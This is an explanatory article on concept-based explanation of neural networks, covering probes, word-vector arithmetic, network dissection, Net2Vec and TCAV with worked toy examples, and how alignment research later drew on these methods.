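# Concept-based explanation of neural networks: network dissection, concept activation vectors and what alignment research took from them

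## Hidden units, directions and probes: what a concept-based explanation is

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that tests whether anything inside a trained neural network corresponds to a property people have a word for, such as stripes, wheels or honesty. Later work built on two methods from 2017. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared individual hidden variables of image classifiers with a long list of labelled concepts. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used weighted combinations of those variables and called their technique Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

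Alignment research, which tries to make advanced AI systems act as intended and to detect deception by them, later adopted tools that look much the same. Some use a language model's internal activations to judge whether a statement is true or false, and others change those activations to alter what the model writes. How much of this did alignment research take from the earlier work, how much did it reinvent, and how much was new?

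Concept-based explanations differ from others in their vocabulary, which *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes as concepts in place of data features, such as the pixels of an image. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, formally define a concept as a function that assigns every possible input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). This definition does not involve a network. To connect the concept to a network, researchers need to find an *extractor*, a second function that approximates the same numbers using only the network's internal values. They therefore start from a concept and look for a component that matches it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, where researchers start from a component and try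 to find out what it does.

### Units and directions

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the unit's activation on that input.

Suppose a toy layer has two units, both with a constant of zero, and that for a photograph of a striped shirt the layer below outputs the numbers 2, 1 and 3. Unit 1 has the weights 1, −1 and 1, so it computes 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. Unit 2 has the weights 0, 4 and −1, so it computes 4 − 3 = 1. The layer has turned the photograph into the activation vector (4, 1), which is a point on a graph with one axis per unit. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of axes, but the geometry is the same. In the convolutional networks common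 in image recognition, a unit, or channel, applies the same weights at each position across the picture, so it produces a small map of activations instead of one number.

Suppose three more pictures go through the toy layer:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Zebra | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Plain wall | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red car | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The sum of the two units' activations separates striped from plain perfectly, though neither unit does so alone. Unit 1 is more active on the plain wall than on the zebra, and unit 2 is more active on the car than on the shirt. The sum is a *direction*, which is a fixed weighted combination of units, here with weights (1, 1). A single unit is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other unit. Reading a direction off an activation vector means taking the dot product, which multiplies each activation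 by its weight and adds the results. Northeastern University's *Week 2*, a course page on language models, uses the dot product to measure how strongly a concept is present.

### Boundaries and gradients

One can find the right weights for two units by looking at a table, but for thousands of units one trains a linear classifier. Given activation vectors in two labelled groups, training picks weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h* + *b* is positive for one group and negative for the other, as far as possible. For the four pictures, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 3.5 separates the groups. The points where *w·h* + *b* equals zero form the boundary, which is a straight line on the graph paper and a flat "hyperplane" in higher dimensions. The weight vector, here (1, 1), is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side. Kim and colleagues named this perpendicular vector a concept activation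 vector, or CAV.

Another method takes less computation. It subtracts the average of the plain pictures, (1, 1), from the average of the striped ones, (2.5, 2.5), to get the *difference of means*, (1.5, 1.5). This vector is parallel to the classifier's here only because the toy data are symmetrical. On real data, the two methods generally give different directions.

Neither recipe touches on what the rest of the network does with the layer. For that one needs a gradient, a list that gives, for each number entering a calculation, how fast the result changes when that number rises a little. If the later layers compute a "zebra" score of 2*h*₁ − *h*₂, the gradient at the toy layer is (2, −1). Raise both activations by 0.01, which is a small step in the stripe direction, and the score goes up by 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. Now suppose that some other class has the score *h*₁ − *h*₂. The same step leaves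 it exactly where it was, because the two changes cancel. The layer still carries the stripes and the linear classifier still finds them without error, but this class score does not depend on them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a classifier may detect a feature without showing the computation that uses it. (In a real network the later layers are not linear, so the gradient differs from one input to the next and holds only for small steps.)

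### Two ancestors: probes and word arithmetic

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear classifiers on every layer of a network and called them probes. Each probe takes the activation vector *h*ₖ of layer *k* and computes softmax(*Wh*ₖ + *b*), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training the probe doesn't change the network, because no training signal passes back into it. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points of the same object.

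In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, and the error fell almost without interruption to 31% at the last block of layers. A layer cannot add information about the photograph that the pixels lacked, but deeper layers make the information easier for a probe to use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion next to the same picture as a dump of hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could not recognize the lion from it in time to escape.

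In these experiments the probes predicted the network's own classes. Alain and Bengio briefly noted that any other set of labels would work, so a probe can test whether a given part of the model holds information about a given factor. Much of the later literature uses probes this way, with concepts as the factors. Another of their results deserved more attention than the paper gave it. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, the random early layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore succeed on activations that training has not shaped, and later work on language models had to devise controls for such cases.

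The other precursor is work on language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a language model on 320 million words of broadcast news and examined its word vectors. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, *apple* − *apples* is close to *car* − *cars*. To complete "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to …", they computed *b* − *a* + *c* and picked the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. *King* − *man* + *woman* gives a vector very close to the one for *queen*. On 8,000 grammatical analogies of this kind, the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, compared with a small fraction of 1% for random guessing.

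*woman* − *man* is a difference of means with a single example on each side, which makes word arithmetic a forerunner of later methods that average over hundreds of examples. The evidence was somewhat weaker than the famous example suggests. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) excluded the question's own words from the search for the nearest word. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) recounts that without this rule, the nearest word is most often the one the sum started from. Linzen's *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) adds that when the two words of the example pair are very similar, the "answer" may just be the starting word's closest neighbour. Word arithmetic can therefore give a correct answer even when a shared direction contributes very little.

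### What saliency maps left out

In the early 2010s, the standard way to explain an image classifier was with a picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixel values. Near a given image, the score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the gradient gives the weights. Plotting the absolute values of these weights produces a saliency map, which is bright where a small change to a pixel would alter the score most. The method takes one backward pass through the network and needs no labels beyond those in the training set.

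Such maps can help locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. But a bright patch over a cat's head could indicate ears, fur or the edge between the cat and the sofa, and the map does not show which. Kim and colleagues objected that each map covers a single image, so a person has to go through many of them to conclude anything about a class, and that the user cannot choose which concept to ask about. They also cited a more serious problem than vagueness, which is that in experiments by Adebayo and others, networks with randomised weights produced maps similar to those of the trained network. Bau and colleagues had a related objection to visualisations in general, that they reduce a network to "images which themselves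 must be interpreted".

### Units or directions?

To explain a network with named concepts instead of image patches, researchers had to decide whether to look for those concepts in individual hidden units or in directions in activation space. Evidence from 2013 to 2016 supported both options.

Researchers commonly interpreted a hidden unit by collecting the images that activated it most and noting what they had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same for random directions in activation space. On handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a round lower stroke, and one random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the top photographs looked equally coherent for units and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the activation space as a whole carries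 the meaning and that the axes corresponding to individual units have no special status. They cited the word vectors of Mikolov and colleagues as an even stronger example.

However, the comparison consists of a few rows of images judged by eye, with no score and no independent raters. Inputs with similar activations tend to look alike, so the top images for almost any direction would probably have something in common.

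A year later, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They trained a network on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labelling any objects. They then showed crowd workers the 60 image segments that most strongly activated each unit and asked them to name the common theme and mark the segments that did not fit it. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the segments fitted the theme. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 115 detected no object. Among the rest, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each to a different sort of lamp. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

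These findings conflict less than they seem to, since many units could be good lamp detectors and random mixtures of units could be just as good. Szegedy and colleagues compared units with random directions but did not count concept detectors, while Zhou and colleagues counted them among units but did not show their workers random directions. The layer also matters. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that hidden units in the fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones, tend to respond to a variety of concepts. Images synthesised to excite them were sometimes hybrids, in one case of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Such units are called *polysemantic*, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives them as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to neurons. Bau and colleagues applied the same measure to both units and directions,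 and found that rotating the axes of one layer removed 80% of its distinct concept detectors.

### Inherited or reinvented

Alignment researchers faced the same choice in language models some years later, though they often described it in different terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how scattered communities, including some in computer vision and language processing, gradually came together under the term *mechanistic interpretability*. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the term to Chris Olah and a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that the terminology partly differs from that of mainstream AI research. When groups read different papers and use different terms, similarities between their methods may be inherited or coincidental, and four tests help to tell which.

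One test is whether the mathematics is the same apart from the names. In the notation of Kůr and colleagues, TCAV's extractor is *w·z* + *β* with a threshold at zero, where *z* is the activation vector, and network dissection selects a single coordinate of *z*. A two-class probe draws the same kind of boundary as TCAV. This test is necessary but rather weak, since linear classifiers are much older than all of these papers and two groups can easily choose one independently.

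Citations are better evidence, provided they appear where a paper introduces its method; they count for less in a long paragraph of related work. Kim and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio, Bau and colleagues, and Szegedy and colleagues to support deriving a CAV from a linear classifier.

Shared people or data can establish a link even without a citation. For example, Kim and colleagues took some of their concept images from the collection that Bau and colleagues assembled.

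The last test is whether later researchers reported a known failure as new. A linear classifier will return a direction for any set of pictures, including a random one. Kim and colleagues warned of this and proposed a remedy. If a later group reports the same problem as a discovery, the warning did not reach them, whether or not the formula did.

A method is *inherited* if its makers took it from earlier work and the link is documented by a citation where they introduce it, a shared author, or reused code or data. It is *reinvented* if they built it in essentially the same way as an earlier method and no such link is documented. The record is incomplete because people read papers they never cite, so some methods classed as reinvented may have been inherited. Network dissection was clearly inherited from the study of scene classifiers, since four of its five authors had also co-written that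 study and they used its human labels to check their own.

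## Network dissection: matching single units to labelled concepts

Zhou and colleagues had relied on crowd workers to name what each unit detects. This is slow for networks with thousands of units, and the workers' judgements are hard to compare between networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues replaced these judgements with a score. They treated each unit as a rough way to outline one concept in a photograph, and measured how well its outline matched the labelled outline of that concept.

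### From activation map to label

The reference outlines come from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which merges five older collections of labelled images. Its vocabulary has 1,197 concepts: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to two categories. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues dropped words for position, such as "left", and any label with fewer than ten images.

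Scoring a unit *k* takes no training, only one pass of the Broden images through the network:

1. Record the unit's activation map for every image.
2. Find the threshold *T*ₖ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally large activations gains no advantage.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's labels, filling the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. The maps are coarse. In VGG-16, a common image classifier, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.
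4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ. This gives a binary mask *M*ₖ, the unit's outline.
5. Compare the mask with the labelled region *L*꜀ of each concept *c*, using the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ ∩ *L*꜀| / Σ |*M*ₖ ∪ *L*꜀|

The numerator counts pixels that lie in both regions and the denominator counts pixels that lie in at least one. Both sums run over all images that have labels in the concept's category. Take two tiny images and the concept "lamp":

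| | Pixels in unit's mask | Lamp pixels | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The IoU is 2/8 = 0.25. (Averaging the two images' separate scores, 0.4 and 0, would give 0.2, but the method adds up the pixels first.)

A unit counts as a detector if its IoU for some concept exceeds 0.04. If it exceeds that threshold for several concepts, it takes the label with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of *unique detectors*, meaning the number of different concepts its units detect, so six lamp units add only one to the count.

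### How demanding is 0.04?

Suppose the mask and the concept cover equal areas and share a fraction *f* of that area. Their union is then 2 − *f* times that area, so the IoU is *f*/(2 − *f*), which reaches the 0.04 threshold when *f* is about 0.077. A unit can therefore be labelled "lamp" when only about 8% of its mask falls on lamps and the mask covers only about 8% of the lamp area.

The fixed 0.5% threshold also limits which concepts can pass. For a large concept, the IoU is highest when the unit's whole mask falls inside it. If the concept covers a share *s* of all pixels, that maximum is 0.005/*s*, which drops below 0.04 once *s* exceeds 0.125. A concept that covers much more than an eighth of all pixels can therefore hardly pass, however closely the unit follows it. For a tiny concept, the maximum is *s*/0.005, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels fails too. These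 limits are approximate, because the sums leave out images without labels in the concept's category and a unit may be unusually active on the images that remain.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried thresholds from 0.25% to 4%. With looser thresholds, more units received labels for colours and textures. One unit matched paintings at 0.5% and another matched horses, but at a looser setting the best match for both was the colour brown. They chose 0.5% to bring out the more specific concept. The label therefore describes the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses, and the unit may do something much more general the rest of the time.

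A unit with a low IoU for a concept outlines it badly but can still respond to it quite reliably. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on VGG-16 with a 1% threshold and 1,825 concepts, using a segmentation network in place of hand-labelled outlines. One unit had an IoU of only 0.09 for "airplane". They then used its peak activation to separate aeroplanes from other objects in photographs from ImageNet, a dataset this VGG-16 had not been trained on, and achieved a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

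The cut-off is easier to defend for comparing networks than for deciding whether a single unit detects a concept. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors in every network but left the ranking of networks the same.

### Whether people agree with the labels

Human raters judged short phrases describing units in AlexNet, trained to recognise scenes. They saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted, along with a phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from the human descriptions collected in the earlier study of scene classifiers.

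| Layer | Units people could interpret | Human labels accepted | Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. The gap varies by type of concept. In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75% of automatic labels and 90% of human ones for object units at conv5, but 39% and 96% for texture units. Some mismatches are near misses, such as "crosswalk" for a unit that people described as "horizontal lines". Others occur because Broden has no label for the concept, and Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example.

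The 71% also somewhat overstates how well the labels fit, because it covers only units that people had already managed to describe, which leaves out 62 of the 256 at conv5, and because the raters saw only the strongest responses. Nobody checked whether "lamp" also describes what the unit responds to in ordinary images.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues' score works for any direction, so they could use it to test the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that random directions are as meaningful as units. They drew a random rotation matrix *Q* and multiplied the activation vector *f*(*x*) of the 256 conv5 units in the scene-trained AlexNet by it. This gave 256 new coordinates, each a random mixture of all the old ones. They scored each new coordinate as though it were a unit.

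The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the angle.

The rotation destroys no information. If *g* is the rest of the network, a new network can undo the rotation and then apply *g*. Its outputs are identical to the original's because *QᵀQ* is the identity matrix, so *g*(*QᵀQf*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)). Zhou and colleagues tested this in practice by retraining AlexNet's upper layers on top of a frozen lower part. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

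So a network can classify equally well with far fewer units that match a concept, and the interpretability of its units has to be measured separately from its accuracy. The experiment is also strong evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' claim, at least for random directions. Their own comparison may have come out differently because they looked only at top images. Zhou and colleagues show a mixed direction whose top images look like a consistent set of heads, though its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit.

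But the experiment does not show that units are the best directions. In the toy layer with four pictures, where only the sum of the two units picked out stripes, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would have created a stripe detector. With 256 axes, a random rotation has almost no chance of landing on a particular useful direction, so the test could have missed many good ones. The 80% figure also depends on the cut-off, because a coordinate that drops from 0.05 to 0.03 is no longer counted. And about a fifth as many concepts still matched random mixtures, which is a reason not to trust any one label too much.

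### What changes the number of detectors

Units in early layers mostly match colours and textures, while units in late layers mostly match objects. Bau and colleagues found the largest number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of ResNet, followed by those of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on single objects, probably because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. The ranking of architectures partly reflects layer width, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the counts by the number of units, VGG ranked first.

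The training task clearly affected which concepts the units detected. Networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received a coloured input.

Two common training techniques also affected which detectors emerged. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. AlexNet trained without it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to speed up training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during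 training, much as they had done deliberately.

Widening conv5 from 256 to 768 units in a version of AlexNet without fully connected layers produced many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

### Does the network need these units?

All the evidence so far is correlational: a unit may be active on beds without the network using its output. The standard test is *ablation*, which sets the unit's output to zero, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much worse the network performs.

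Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this at DeepMind and reached a discouraging result. They measured how far a unit favours one class of image:

selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

Here *μ*max is the unit's average activation on the class with the highest average, and *μ*rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If the network relied mainly on selective units, removing them should harm its performance most. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. Batch normalisation also lowered selectivity,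 in line with what Bau and colleagues had found for concepts. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even harm performance.

Morcos and colleagues also questioned one of the arguments for network dissection, Bau and colleagues' finding that networks with more object detectors did better on a separate task, recognising human actions. They pointed out that this compared networks of different sizes and depths, so the larger networks may simply have had more detectors and also done better on the task.

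Three of the creators of network dissection replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). The team took a scene classifier and removed one unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The network had 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points on one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points. At conv5, more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10 points on at least one class when removed.

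The largest of 365 drops will usually be above zero by chance, so these figures need a comparison. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, and the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy. They confirmed the earlier finding that selectivity does not predict damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does predict damage to the worst-hit class. A high IoU with a Broden concept also predicts this damage, though less strongly. Both sets of results hold up because the two groups measured different things.

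In the 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues moved from single units to small groups. They looked at how well the network separates ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance is 50%:

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski-resort accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

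Removing the 20 units barely affected accuracy over all classes, which went from 53.3% to 52.6%. Averaged over all 365 scene classes, removing a class's own top 20 units left accuracy on that class at 53.0%, close to chance, while removing the other 492 reduced it by 3.6%. Network dissection had labelled the top four ski-resort units as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees, all of which one would expect in a ski-resort scene. But Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much removing them reduced accuracy on the class, and looked at the labels afterwards. The experiment shows that a few units carry most of the information about a class, and the labels make that finding easier to understand. It does not show that one could predict from the labels alone which units matter.

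Ablation can also make useful units look useless. If two units do the same job, removing either one changes little. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes some of the conflicting results to this. Ablation also shows only what a trained network relies on, not whether it could have learned to work without it. To address this, Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. The networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse.

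That is good evidence about class selectivity, but network dissection measures how well units match concepts. A unit that detects trees helps to recognise forests, parks and ski resorts, so it may not be very selective for any one class. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched concepts tended to matter to many classes. Morcos and colleagues had noted that they did not measure selectivity for features such as trees. The rotation experiment gives a better reason to doubt that networks need concept units, because it produces an equally accurate network with far fewer of them.

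### Adding and removing objects in generated images

Image generators allow a more direct test, because the effect of a unit appears in the picture. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to turn random numbers into realistic images by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) labelled a generator's units by comparing their activation maps with the objects in the finished image. They then set chosen units to zero or to a fixed high value and measured the difference in how much of the object appeared, which they call the average causal effect. A unit can correlate with an object without producing it, so they searched directly for the group of units with the largest effect.

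In a network that generates images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator represents chairs as part of what makes a room a conference room. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms.

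The method could also repair a generator. Researchers looked through top images by hand and picked out 20 units that produced visible glitches, which took about ten minutes. Removing these units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for images generated after the random removal.

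Forcing 20 "door" units on in images of churches produced doors whose size and style suited the building, but only in plausible places. The same values applied to the sky or a tree produced no door, so later layers must combine the signal with its surroundings. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees from a church generator. This reduced tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had covered.

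These tests are much more convincing evidence of causation than an IoU score. They also changed a model's output by writing new values into its activations, some years before steering vectors did the same in language models. But almost every successful intervention required changing a group of units. Removing the 20 best tree units left nearly half of the tree pixels in place, and the generator often drew windows while a unit that matched windows was inactive.

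### From one unit to a weighted combination

Bau and colleagues (2017) expected networks to spread some concepts over several units, and they scored units one at a time to measure how far concepts were instead captured by single units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how far concepts were spread over several units. They reasoned that a layer usually has far fewer units than a network needs concepts, so at least some concepts must share units. Alignment researchers later studied a related idea as superposition. *Network Dissection* includes examples of shared units in GoogLeNet, where one unit responds to both horses and dogs and another responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

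Net2Vec keeps Broden, the 0.5% threshold and the IoU score, but replaces the single unit with a weighted vote. For each concept it learns one weight per unit, *w*ₖ, and predicts

*M*(*x*) = σ(Σₖ *w*ₖ · [*A*ₖ(*x*) > *T*ₖ])

at every pixel. The bracket is 1 where unit *k* exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A pixel belongs to the concept when the result is above one half, which happens when the weights of the active units add up to more than zero. Giving one unit a weight of 1 and all others 0 brings back network dissection, so the two methods are directly comparable.

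On average, combinations beat single units in every category of concept, both at outlining concepts and at telling whether an image contains them. The advantage began in the first layer. Combinations did up to four times as well even for colours, which a single unit might be expected to capture. Outlining worked best with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many units also contributed to several concepts.

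Some of this advantage is built in, because a single unit is one of the combinations that training can choose. The best combination can therefore never do worse than the best single unit on the training images. The results are still informative because Fong and Vedaldi measured them on held-out images and the gains were often large. As with any probe, though, good results don't show that the later layers use the concept.

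Net2Vec's results are consistent with the rotation experiment, since units match concepts better than random directions do, but directions chosen for a concept match it better than units do. Later researchers have therefore tended to treat the difference between units and directions as one of degree. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses network dissection, Net2Vec and a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 units as baselines for the same task. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a "unit" more broadly, as any single number computed from a network's input, which includes neurons, directions and the entries of sparse autoencoders.

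Fong and Vedaldi predicted whether an image contains a concept by averaging each unit's activation over the image, taking a weighted sum of the averages with learned weights, and adding a constant. Kim and colleagues derived their concept activation vectors from the same kind of linear classifier, but they also measured how much a network's predictions change as its activations move in a vector's direction.

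## TCAV: measuring how much a concept direction matters to a prediction

Network dissection and Net2Vec can test only for concepts already labelled in a dataset such as Broden. Kim and colleagues wanted to test for any concept a user could think of. The user defines the concept by supplying pictures that show it. The concept does not have to be among the network's class labels or in its training data, and the network does not have to be retrained. The result is one number for a whole class, such as the fraction of zebra photographs whose "zebra" score would rise if their activations became slightly more "striped".

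### From example pictures to a score

TCAV tests one concept, one class *k* and one layer at a time:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped fabrics, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activation vectors at the chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the concept's side, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV, *v*.
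5. For each picture *x* of class *k*, compute the gradient of the class score at that layer and take its dot product with *v*. The result is the picture's conceptual sensitivity, *S*(*x*).
6. Count the pictures for which *S*(*x*) is positive and divide by the number of pictures in the class. This is the TCAV score.

Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's activation maps into one long vector. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this vector would contain 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers, so the CAV would have separate weights for stripes at the top left and stripes at the bottom right. Averaging each unit over the picture, as Fong and Vedaldi did, would leave only 512 numbers. A linear classifier with 100,352 weights can separate almost any two small sets of pictures it trains on, so its accuracy is informative only on pictures held back from training. Kim and colleagues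 used a test set a third the size of the training set.

The sensitivity in step 5 is a *directional derivative*, the rate at which the class score changes as the activations begin to move along *v*. If *h* is the activation vector of picture *x*, and *g*ₖ(*h*) is the score that the rest of the network computes from it for class *k*, then

*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [*g*ₖ(*h* + ε*v*) − *g*ₖ(*h*)] / ε = ∇*g*ₖ(*h*) · *v*

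The score *g*ₖ is the *logit*, the network's raw output for a class before softmax. Saliency maps use the same kind of derivative with respect to single pixels, while TCAV takes it with respect to a concept at an internal layer. *S* therefore depends on how the network's later layers use the activations, which an IoU does not. However, *S* describes only the effect of very small steps, whereas later work on steering vectors added whole vectors to a model's activations.

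### A worked example

In the toy layer with two units, the classifier that separated striped from plain pictures had the weights (1, 1). Scaled to length 1, the CAV is about (0.71, 0.71). Suppose the later layers compute the zebra score as

*g*(*h*) = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 3 · max(0, *h*₁ − 3)

Unit 1 then raises the score until its activation reaches 3 and lowers it from there on, as might happen if very strong activity in unit 1 were typical of barcodes. Four zebra photographs go through the network:

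| Photograph | Activations | Gradient of zebra score | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| B | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| C | (2, 5) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| D | (5, 2) | (−2, 1) | −0.71 |

For photograph A, *S* is 1 × 0.71 + 1 × 0.71, or 1.41 after rounding. For D it is −2 × 0.71 + 1 × 0.71 = −0.71, so a slightly more striped activation vector would lower the network's score for "zebra". Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

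Without the bend at *h*₁ = 3, the score would be a weighted sum of the two units, so all four photographs would have the same gradient and the same *S*, and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that this happens in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which has no nonlinear step after it, and they leave such layers out of their tests.

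### Readable from a layer, or used by the network?

TCAV produces two measurements that are easy to confuse. The accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether a concept can be read from the layer, and the sensitivity *S* shows whether the class score responds to that concept. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between a concept being encoded and being used.

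A classifier can find a concept without error even when *S* is zero for a class, as happens in the toy layer with stripes and the class whose score is *h*₁ − *h*₂.

Conversely, a vector may not represent its concept at all. Even if the classifier does no better than guessing on new pictures, its boundary has a perpendicular vector, and one can compute *S* along it. The score then measures the network's response to some direction, but there is little reason to call that direction "striped". The classifier must therefore be accurate for the TCAV score to be about the concept. When Nicolson and colleagues studied how CAVs behave, for example, they kept only vectors whose classifiers reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out pictures.

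Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of the concept classifiers and the TCAV scores across the layers of image classifiers. Accuracy was high for colours throughout the network, while for people and objects it rose in the later layers. They treat these accuracies as a rough lower bound on where the network learns a concept, since a better classifier might find it earlier. The TCAV scores showed that textures such as stripes influenced the zebra class in fairly early layers, while the influence of a race concept on the class "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output.

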